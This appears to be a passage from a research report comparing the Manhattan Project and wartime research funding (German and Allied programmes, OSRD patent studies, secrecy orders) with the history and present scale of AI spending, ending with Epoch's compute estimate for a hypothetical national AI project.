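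Mark Walker, a historian of German science under the Nazis, considers the German and American programmes comparable for more than two years, until the summer of 1942. Around then, experimental piles in Leipzig and Chicago both produced more neutrons than their starting sources supplied. But the Leipzig pile was much smaller, with about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's pile in Chicago contained 32,000 kilograms of graphite.

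The German Army had lost interest by then. In December 1941, with its advance on Moscow failing, Army Ordnance told the institutes that it could justify the work only if a usable result was certain in the foreseeable future. It handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council in 1942. That June, Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that Germany had no method of enriching uranium on a large scale and so could not make a bomb. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker for a large reactor.

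*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the budget of Germany's wartime nuclear programme at about 10 million marks. The V-2 rocket programme cost 2 billion marks, about 200 times as much. The last German pile had still not achieved a self-sustaining reaction when Allied officers dismantled it in a wine cellar at Haigerloch in April 1945.

### Why there was no German bomb

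After the war, Heisenberg blamed a technical error. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, both work. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured the best German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the programme relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Heisenberg said that Bothe had left air between the graphite blocks, and Weart and Reed repeat the claim that the measurement was wrong.

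Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that air gaps had made no noticeable difference. Bothe's figure was about 20 per cent too high because he, like Fermi, used an incorrect value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Even on the corrected figures, the German graphite absorbed almost twice as many neutrons as the best graphite Fermi obtained, mainly because it contained more boron. This supports Bothe's practical conclusion, but Popp and colleagues go too far in citing the work as showing that his measurement was "absolutely correct".

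The Americans came close to making the same choice. Fermi and Bothe each burned a graphite sample in January 1941 to measure the impurities in the ash, and in both cases most of the boron probably escaped with the smoke. Szilard suspected this, but the manufacturer's physicist disagreed. The Americans solved the problem by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, raising furnace temperatures to about 3,000°C, and using the highest wartime priority to take over the largest manufacturer's production capacity. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke from coal.

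These findings also weaken Weart's suggestion that keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret might have changed the war. If Fermi had published it, German physicists might have looked harder for pure graphite, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. Park and colleagues believe that experimental errors produced Fermi's encouraging number.

Germany was also short of uranium metal. It produced about 13.7 tonnes during the whole war, while the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge alone held 100 tonnes. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if a major effort had begun by mid-1940. A shortage of resources therefore only partly explains why Germany did not build a bomb. The regime found 2 billion marks and some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers for the V-2, a third of whom died.

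Historians disagree most about whether German scientists tried to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out the basic physics of a bomb made from nearly pure uranium-235, and nobody in Germany produced an equivalent analysis. German physicists read McMillan and Abelson's letter and recognised that a reactor could make a new explosive. But by February 1942 they had done no experimental work on it, and they had no cyclotron suitable for making even traces of plutonium.

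Conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded in 1945 support this view. Ten captured German scientists were being held at Farm Hall, an English country house, when they heard about Hiroshima. In extracts quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Heisenberg suggests that some American dilettante has fooled his own government. Walker attributes Heisenberg's confusion at Farm Hall to a temporary lapse and argues that the scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed. In 1942 Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would be explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect". This is hard to reconcile with the Federation of American Scientists' claim that German scientists quietly agreed to play down the possibility of a bomb.

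The German Army's decision and the shortage of materials are the best-supported explanations for Germany's failure to build a bomb, because both appear in documents from the time. The scientists' motives are much less certain. Most of their statements about them came after the war, when physicists who had worked for Hitler had good reason to say that they had held back.

### What the Allies knew

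In 1943 Groves began a serious effort to learn about German nuclear work. This included the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team captured letters and files belonging to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read them and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems to have fully accepted this only in the spring of 1945, after Alsos had seized the German scientists and their materials.

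There had been many earlier signs. About 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read this literature early in the war and found it reassuring. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a wartime book by Heisenberg on cosmic rays. In March 1944 Oppenheimer told a security officer that a new German paper seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but warned that it could be a deception.

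The Federation of American Scientists writes that British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that no German bomb was coming, but apparently made little effort to alert their American colleagues. Groves knew the British view. In January 1944 he agreed that a German weapon was unlikely, but said he couldn't rule one out while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. This was reasonable for an officer preparing for the worst case, and it meant that only occupying Germany would settle the question.

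German scientists were just as poorly informed about the United States. In 1942, Heisenberg argued that his research should continue because the United States might build a bomb, and he got support for a small programme. Fear of a rival therefore helped nuclear research win support in both countries, but it brought large sums only in the United States, which believed it could finish a bomb in time.

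### Why the work went on after the fear had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left when the German threat disappeared. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also realised that if the Americans needed so long to build a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to build one first. Late in 1944 he heard that Germany had abandoned its project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers told him not to discuss his reasons, so colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the familiar story of a man leaving on principle. Rotblat did not give his account publicly until 1985.

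Almost everyone else stayed. The first organised objections were to using the bomb rather than building it, and came from the Chicago laboratory, which had largely finished its main task. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

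Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces his work from the Einstein letter to this petition. Seventy scientists signed the version of 17 July, the day after the first test. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through Army channels, and there is no evidence that Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Szilard could not take his case to the public because of secrecy, which he had himself urged on physicists in 1939.

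Rotblat recalled that his colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the theory would prove correct. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to leave the moral question to other people. This is one man's memory of conversations forty years earlier, and it covers only scientists, so it can't explain why the government carried on.

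The war with Japan gave the government enough reason to continue the project. Officials had discussed a Japanese target, the fleet at Truk in the Pacific, as early as May 1943, well before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. The Soviet Union probably mattered too, at least to Groves. He testified in 1954 that within weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy, which makes Rotblat's account of the dinner more believable. But this testimony is better evidence of Groves's own views than of Roosevelt's reasons for continuing.

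Popp and colleagues emphasise momentum, arguing that by 1944 the programme had become too large to stop. Officials did worry about how much they had spent. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the home-front war effort, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. But finishing the bomb may have made sense regardless of past spending. Most of the plants were standing by the end of 1944, so the remaining cost was small compared with what a working weapon seemed to offer while the war continued.

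### Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan

Five of the countries at war had atomic programmes that began from much the same published physics but received very different amounts of money.

| Country | Start | Scale during the war | Main decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small grants from 1939, Army programme from 1942 | 130,000 people at the peak, about $1.75 billion to August 1945 | Full-scale production from 1942 | First test in July 1945 |
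| Britain | MAUD Committee in 1940 | Research teams, many of whose members later moved to North America | Judged a bomb feasible in 1941, joined the US project in 1943 | Own test in October 1952 |
| Germany | Official research from April 1939 | A few dozen scientists, about 10 million marks | Army gave up the project in 1942 | No self-sustaining reactor |
| Soviet Union | Dedicated laboratory from 1943 | One small laboratory | Top priority from August 1945 | First reactor in December 1946, test in August 1949 |
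| Japan | Army and Navy projects from 1941 to 1943 | Two small research teams | Never moved to production | No useful amount of enriched uranium |

Britain was the first to show on paper that a bomb was practical. The MAUD report of July 1941, written mostly by James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, described the weapon with remarkable accuracy and estimated that a uranium separation plant would cost only about £5 million. But Britain had little industry to spare and was within range of German bombers. It joined the American programme under an agreement of August 1943 and built its own bomb after the war, when the United States had stopped sharing information.

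The Soviet Union had better intelligence on its rivals than any other state. Its spies passed on British and American secrets during the war, but Igor Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow remained small while the country was fighting for survival. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. It employed huge numbers of workers, many of them prisoners, and tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb four years later. According to Reed, the designers of the first Soviet reactor also worked from stolen plans of a Hanford pile.

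In Japan, the Army supported Yoshio Nishina's attempt in Tokyo to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, and the Navy supported a separate group in Kyoto. A panel of physicists advising the Navy decided that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States probably could not build one in time for the war. An air raid in April 1945 destroyed Nishina's apparatus.

War alone was not enough to produce a bomb, since all five countries were at war and only one built a weapon before the war ended. Scientific knowledge was not enough either, since Britain had the best theory in 1941 but did not build a bomb during the war. The Soviet record also casts doubt on how much fear of a rival mattered. Spies reported on the American project for years before Stalin gave his own programme top priority, and he seems to have needed proof that the weapon worked.

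The comparison can't isolate the effect of money, because the United States also had petroleum coke, cyclotrons, many of Europe's refugee physicists and distance from the fighting. The five programmes weren't independent either, since Britain gave its findings to the Americans and the Soviets stole from both. Every new nuclear power after 1945, starting with the Soviet Union, built its bomb without a world war under way. The war may have been necessary for building the first bomb so quickly, when nobody knew whether it would work. After Hiroshima showed that it did, rivalry between states was enough to lead others to build their own.

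### How a feared rival keeps a programme going

The American case suggests a general pattern. Fear of a rival helps to secure funding and justify secrecy, the secrecy makes it harder to check whether the fear is well founded, and by the time the fear has gone there are other reasons to continue the programme.

Fear of a German bomb brought nuclear research only small sums until there was also a plausible design and a war. Secrecy on both sides then affected this fear. Germany hid part of its programme from the Allies, although open journals revealed a good deal about it. American officials controlled both the intelligence and the discussion of it, so physicists who doubted the German threat could not test or share their doubts. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told selected members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing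 the race in the past tense. Few of the people building the bomb could have known that his view had changed.

The Alsos mission shows that a government can find out whether its fear of a rival is justified if it decides to, but the mission came too late to affect the main spending decisions and was possible only because Allied armies had advanced into German-held territory. Governments in a peacetime race, such as the one American officials now describe with China over AI, can't inspect a rival's laboratories in this way.

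The scientists of 1941 had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It controlled the Czech uranium mines and the only large heavy-water plant in the world, in Norway. The MAUD report suggested that a bomb would be cheap enough for any industrial power. Even with hindsight, Popp and colleagues can't completely rule out that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started work by mid-1940, although they conclude that the idea of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb" has no credibility. A small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic weapon justified a large effort to build one first.

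That argument weakened as the work progressed, partly because the Americans had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on plants that were still not producing enough material. This gave them reason to doubt that a bombed and blockaded Germany could be building such plants unnoticed. Rotblat worked this out from the Americans' slow progress, without any secret intelligence.

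## Statistical studies of wartime and military research funding

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of public money by comparing hundreds of places, firms or contracts instead of a few national programmes. Most of their evidence concerns radar, electronics and other ordinary military research, so it is only indirectly relevant to the bomb. But it helps measure how private invention changed when the state paid for research, ordered firms to keep secrets or told them what to build.

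### What happened where OSRD spent its money

Besides fission, OSRD paid for work on radar, rockets, penicillin and much else. At the wartime peak, the US government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2023, studies how this surge affected American invention over the next 25 years. Gross and Sampat collected the records of 2,254 contracts with 461 firms and universities, worth $462 million at the time, and identified 3,137 patents that came out of OSRD's research.

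Their unit of comparison is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county. An example is communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory. For each cluster, they calculated what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 OSRD had funded. They then tested whether clusters with a higher share produced more patents in each year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation is:

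ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + the cluster's usual level + the national level that year

The equation has a separate β for each year, which measures how strongly patenting that year was associated with wartime funding. Heavily and lightly funded clusters grew at similar rates until 1940, whereas β would have risen during the 1930s if OSRD had simply picked places that were already pulling ahead. The heavily funded clusters jumped ahead during the war, fell back when the contracts ended, then pulled away again over the next two decades. In Middlesex, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, returned to roughly their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times as numerous as in 1935.

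Gross and Sampat find that by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the figure for the top quarter of funded clusters at 60 per cent. They also report that doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 30 per cent more patents by 1970, but their estimate for company patents alone is smaller, with a β of 0.188 for the late 1960s, or about 14 per cent more patents per doubling.

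OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. Nearly half its money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology, and senior figures from all three helped to run it. Gross and Sampat argue that this matters less than it might seem, because OSRD chose projects for their use in the current war rather than their long-term promise. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because it regarded rockets as weapons for future wars. (Germany had the opposite priority.)

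A more serious objection is that electronics might have boomed after the war anyway, which would have raised patenting in many of the clusters that OSRD had funded. The basic equation does not account for a boom in one field, but Gross and Sampat also ran the analysis separately for each broad field. Within electrical and electronic technology, patenting still grew more in counties with more OSRD funding, and the effect reached 40 per cent by 1970. A general boom in electronics is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

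The gains came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, and patenting declined after the war in clusters that had received only a little OSRD money. Part of the 40 to 50 per cent gap probably reflects research that moved from one place to another rather than extra invention.

Gross and Sampat compared US patents with British and French ones, field by field, to see whether the United States as a whole had changed. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded quarter of fields was over 40 per cent higher, relative to Britain and France, than the pre-war pattern would predict. The war damaged Britain and France far more than the United States, but that would explain the result only if the damage had held them back more in electronics than in other fields. The comparison is good evidence that the war changed what Americans invented,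 but weaker evidence that they invented more in total.

### Why the effect lasted after the contracts ended

OSRD closed after the war, yet the gap between clusters kept growing until at least 1970. Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for this growth. Almost all of it came from patents that did not cite OSRD patents, which suggests that later inventors were mostly not building directly on wartime inventions. Firms that had not been OSRD contractors accounted for most of the growth. Cold War research funding does not appear to explain it either, because the effect was about the same size in clusters where the government funded many patents after the war as in clusters where it funded few.

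Gross and Sampat conclude that the OSRD contracts had brought together enough skilled people, firms and laboratories to attract more, a process economists call agglomeration. Companies from other counties, companies from other fields and companies that had never held a patent began patenting in the funded clusters. By the late 1960s the largest patent holder in a funded cluster had a smaller share of its patents, and inventors there were citing their neighbours' patents more often. The contracts also seem to have led to more jobs. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents had roughly 90 per cent more employment in the related electrical industries than counties without them, although they had no pre-war employment figures to compare.

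However, these tests cover government research funding but not government purchases. Fairchild's patents on early microchips would presumably count as private in this analysis because the firm had no military research money for that work, even though the government was the main buyer of the first chips. Steady military orders may have kept the clusters growing after the research contracts ended, so Gross and Sampat's evidence doesn't establish that a single burst of public money is enough to start an industry.

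Studies of later programmes have found similar local effects. Gross and Sampat cite Kantor and Whalley, who found that manufacturing grew faster in US counties that did research for the space race. They also cite Schweiger and colleagues, who found that people in the "science cities" that the Soviet government created for strategic research now have higher incomes, more education and more patents than people in comparable Russian towns. State ownership evidently did not prevent these gains, though the researchers measured them long after the Soviet state had collapsed.

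### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The US government also intervened in research that it had not funded. A law of July 1940 allowed the Patent Office to withhold a patent for as long as it thought necessary and to order the applicant to keep the invention secret. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. Four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it. Applicants could offer their inventions to the government but could not appeal the orders, and from 1941 they risked up to two years in prison for disclosing their inventions.

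Officials had lifted many of the secrecy orders by the autumn of 1945. On 30 November they cancelled the rest, except for those that the reviewing agencies asked to keep. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year, mostly on nuclear inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) used this mass release to study how secrecy had affected firms. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Large firms suffered less, and the effects were strongest among firms that had no part in the wartime research effort. One likely reason is that a war contractor could still sell a secret invention to the government, while other firms often had no legal customer.

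Secrecy also held back later inventors. Patents that had stayed secret for a long time received fewer citations afterwards, which Gross attributes to follow-up inventions that were never made. His case study of DuPont suggests that the company could not bring its secret inventions to market while the orders were in force. But a fall in patenting does not necessarily mean a fall in research, because a firm that had lost one invention to a secrecy order might keep the next one to itself instead of patenting it. Officials who met in August 1945 to discuss a peacetime policy worried that secrecy would lead inventors to hide their work.

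The orders seem to have kept technical information out of print. Gross took new terms from the titles of secret patents and searched for them in other patents and in the wider literature. These terms rarely appeared there until after the war. The test can't detect espionage, however, which is how the Soviet Union obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because officials had exempted them from the mass release. His results therefore apply to temporary secrecy over technologies that firms hoped to sell. They are arguably more relevant to AI than to the bomb, because AI companies depend on sales to pay for their research. A secrecy order meant to keep a model from a foreign rival would also prevent the company from selling it to customers.

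Peacetime secrecy orders are much rarer. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. In 2012 it asked for public comments on using secrecy to protect economic security as well as national security. Business groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research.

### Whether public defence research displaces private research

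A government that pays for research might only be funding work that companies would have done themselves. It might also hire away the scientists those companies need. Economists call these effects crowding out. They call the opposite effect, in which public money leads firms to spend more of their own, crowding in.

Measuring either effect is difficult because governments don't allocate research money at random. If a government supports industries that are already growing, public and private spending will rise together even if neither causes the other. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this by studying defence research, because defence budgets respond to wars and foreign threats more than to the commercial prospects of particular industries. They used national changes in defence spending to predict how much defence research money each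 industry would receive, then measured how private research responded to the predicted amount. Their data cover industries in many rich countries and individual firms in France.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to roughly 5 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect known as crowding in. This is evidence against the idea that military research usually displaces private research, but it comes from ordinary changes in budgets. The effect could be very different in a crash programme, because one on the scale of OSRD's can hardly avoid taking people away from other work. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD's research already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists.

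How a government writes its research contracts also affects the innovation it gets. From 2018, the US Air Force's grant programme for small businesses ran open competitions, in which firms proposed their own ideas, alongside conventional ones, in which officials specified the product they wanted. Howell, Rathje and colleagues found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025) that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's use of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and made the programme more dependent on its existing contractors.

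Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won a competition with firms that narrowly lost the same one, a method known as regression discontinuity. This design is stronger than a simple comparison of winners and losers, since better firms are more likely to win. Open competitions also attracted different firms, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that this was not the only reason for the competitions' success. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report that even conventional awards led to innovation when the topic was less specific.

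The Manhattan Project had an extremely specific goal, but the government left open how to make bomb material and paid for several rival methods at once, so the project is not a clear counterexample. The government was also buying a weapon with no commercial use. The Air Force results are a better guide to buying software or drones from small firms, which may know more than officials about what is possible.

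### When the wartime model might work elsewhere

In their paper on the wartime model, Gross and Sampat argue that several features of OSRD are still relevant, especially in a crisis, but they warn against generalising too far from the Second World War. Their history of the agency describes some conditions that helped it succeed but that a modern government might not be able to reproduce.

OSRD set its priorities with the armed forces, which knew what they needed, and had separate offices to advise on production and to get new equipment into the field. It could also accept failures, such as its attempt to make synthetic penicillin, because speed mattered more than cost. A government that wanted new technology in general, without an urgent problem to solve, would find it harder to decide what to fund and when to stop.

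The federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture before the war, so OSRD was also adding to a small base. According to Gross and Sampat, firms had not pursued some of the technologies that OSRD later developed, even when the idea was already known. OSRD could therefore recruit university physicists for problems that few companies were working on. Frontier AI companies already employ many of the leading researchers and spend very large sums of their own. A government AI programme would have to hire from those companies or work through them, and it is much less clear that its funding would produce research that would not have happened anyway.

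### How much of the bomb these studies capture

OSRD authorised $18.1 million for fission research before it handed the work to the Army in 1943, about 1 per cent of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. OSRD's entire contract spending, on everything from radar to malaria drugs, was only a quarter of the cost of the bomb. Gross and Sampat include nearly 400 patents from a list of Manhattan Project inventions, but only those that came from OSRD contracts.

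Patent counts are also a poor measure of a weapons programme. Gross and Sampat count 14 OSRD patents from Santa Fe County, New Mexico, in the field that covers nuclear technology and X-rays, compared with 216 from Middlesex County in communications. Most of the 14 presumably came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, which took more than half of the Manhattan Project's money, count for even less on this measure.

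These studies compare places that received more public money with places that received less, or one kind of government contract with another, so none of them can show whether a state would build a decisive weapon sooner than private firms would. Economists would need cases in which a state programme and a private one pursued the same weapon, and there are none in nuclear history. An average over thousands of inventions would be a weak guide in any case, because the value of the Manhattan Project to the government depended on a single result arriving before the war ended, and a programme could raise patenting by 50 per cent without meeting such a deadline.

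The studies provide even less evidence about safety, because data on patents, jobs and research budgets don't record accidents, thefts or decisions to use a weapon. Gross's work on secrecy comes closest, but it measures only whether information was published.

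## Who has paid for AI research, and how the sums compare

The US government paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, when the work was cheap. Private companies took over the leading research after about 2012 and have paid for it as it became expensive. Funding for the atomic bomb came in the opposite order, with foundations paying for the early physics and the government later paying for the production plants.

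### The government's early money

The first grant for AI was private. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation, which had also backed Lawrence's cyclotron, gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on whether machines could simulate intelligence. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), two of the four organisers worked for Bell Laboratories and IBM, and companies paid their own researchers to attend. IBM soon became less enthusiastic about AI, and an internal report from about 1960 argued against broad support for it.

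Military money became far more important. The US Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office, whose grants turned a few small AI projects into a field with its own university centres. From then until the 1990s, the agency provided most of the country's funding for AI research, but the sums were modest. One of its projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

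Congress reduced this freedom in 1969, when it restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, an attempt to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA planned to develop better chips, faster computers and AI software in parallel and then connect them. To interest the armed forces, it chose three applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy.

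DARPA's Strategic Computing programme cost an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). Even without adjusting for forty years of inflation, that is less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project. The programme never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, and DARPA reorganised its stronger parts into a programme for high-performance computing. Contractors struggled to meet their milestones, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed when cheaper workstations overtook them. It is still misleading to call the programme a failure, according to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, even though there were at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it.

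DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, which gave them unusual, though not complete, access. The agency later withdrew its funding. The official responsible thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

Strategic Computing had less money than the Manhattan Project and a harder scientific problem. Physicists in 1942 could at least estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, but nobody in 1983 could say what machine intelligence would require.

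A university breakthrough drew private money into AI research. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics chips made for video games, and Google hired its members the next year. Larger networks kept giving better results, and companies with big online businesses could afford the chips to train them and expected to profit. Industry now produces over 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. These companies also benefited from earlier public spending. Federal agencies had supplied the vast majority of university funds for computing research, and so had paid to train many of the people the industry hired.

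### Today's spending as a share of the economy

The usual way to compare projects eighty years apart is by their share of gross domestic product (GDP). The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* calculates that the bomb and the moon landings each cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP in their most expensive year. It puts the Manhattan Project's peak in 1946, which is hard to reconcile with monthly accounts that show spending peaking in August 1944, so the figure is approximate.

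The 0.8 per cent of GDP that some comparisons give for Apollo is a figure for the whole of NASA, and it may be too high even for that. Apollo accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so if Apollo alone was 0.4 per cent of GDP, all of NASA was about 0.6 per cent.

Spending in a peak year is also a poor guide to the total. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five fiscal years and Apollo cost $98 billion over fourteen. Chessen and Martell (2025) write in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that both consumed about 0.4 per cent of GDP "annually", but that figure is correct only for their peak years.

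US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Economic impact of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. This is three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share, but it includes the ordinary computing equipment that businesses were buying before the boom. Spending on computing infrastructure averaged about 0.7 per cent of GDP between 2015 and 2022. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) attributed about 0.8 per cent of GDP to AI, or twice the Manhattan peak. Even this may be slightly too high, because for computers, the largest part of the estimate, Epoch AI counts all spending above the earlier trend as AI, which could include some unrelated business equipment.

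Company accounts give larger numbers because they include buildings and equipment abroad, and some that have nothing to do with AI. According to Klein's *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, equal to 2 per cent of US output. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), expected global AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

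Investors put $285.9 billion into US private AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is about fourteen times the value of all US public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, which came to about $20.4 billion. The companies use much of the private investment to buy or rent computing power, so adding it to capital spending would count some of it twice. In China, by contrast, private investment was only $12.4 billion, but Quartz reports that state-backed funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

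Federal research budgets are far smaller by comparison. The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), which describes this research as meant to complement industry's investment. For fiscal 2027, the administration sought $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, partly for supercomputers, GovExec (2026) reports. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise the budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, from $11 million to $28 million.

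Defence budgets are much larger. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk. That included $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", close to the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said his company would spend on computing in 2026. But the $46 billion covers several years, and Congress may not approve the full request.

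Part of the plan also depends on reconciliation, a special procedure outside the annual spending bills. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found that a $4.2 billion line for AI infrastructure relied on it entirely. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $350 billion of the department's $1,450 billion request depends on the same procedure. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes a separate request of nearly $55 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. Most of that money is probably not for AI research.

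The table puts these sums on one scale. The last three rows assume a US GDP of $30.5 trillion.

| Spending | What it covers | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | One federal programme | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | One federal programme | 0.4% |
| AI data centres and equipment, first quarter of 2026 | United States, AI only | 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure, first quarter of 2026 | United States, all uses | 1.4% |
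| Five cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | Worldwide, all uses | 2% |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | Worldwide, AI only | 3% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | Money put into US companies | 0.9% |
| Federal AI research request, fiscal 2026 | Civilian and military research | 0.01% |
| Defence request for AI and joint command, fiscal 2027 | Includes money for later years | 0.2% |

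The fairest comparison for the Manhattan Project's 0.4 per cent is the 0.8 per cent spent on American AI infrastructure. But that spending is divided among many competing companies, whereas the Manhattan Project was a single organisation with one goal.

### Epoch's estimate of a national AI project

If the US government did gather this spending into one project, it could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published with Epoch AI. That would be about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote in July 2025. They assumed that the government would start the project, consolidate private computing power, and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They were not predicting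 or recommending such a project.

They estimated the available computing power in two ways. One started from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, based on the 0.8 per cent figure for NASA:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the fraction of the budget that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 per cent more computing each year. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second. There are 8,640,000 seconds in 100 days. The 0.4 is the fraction of their theoretical speed that chips reach during training. The final 2 is the speedup if engineers use less precise numbers.

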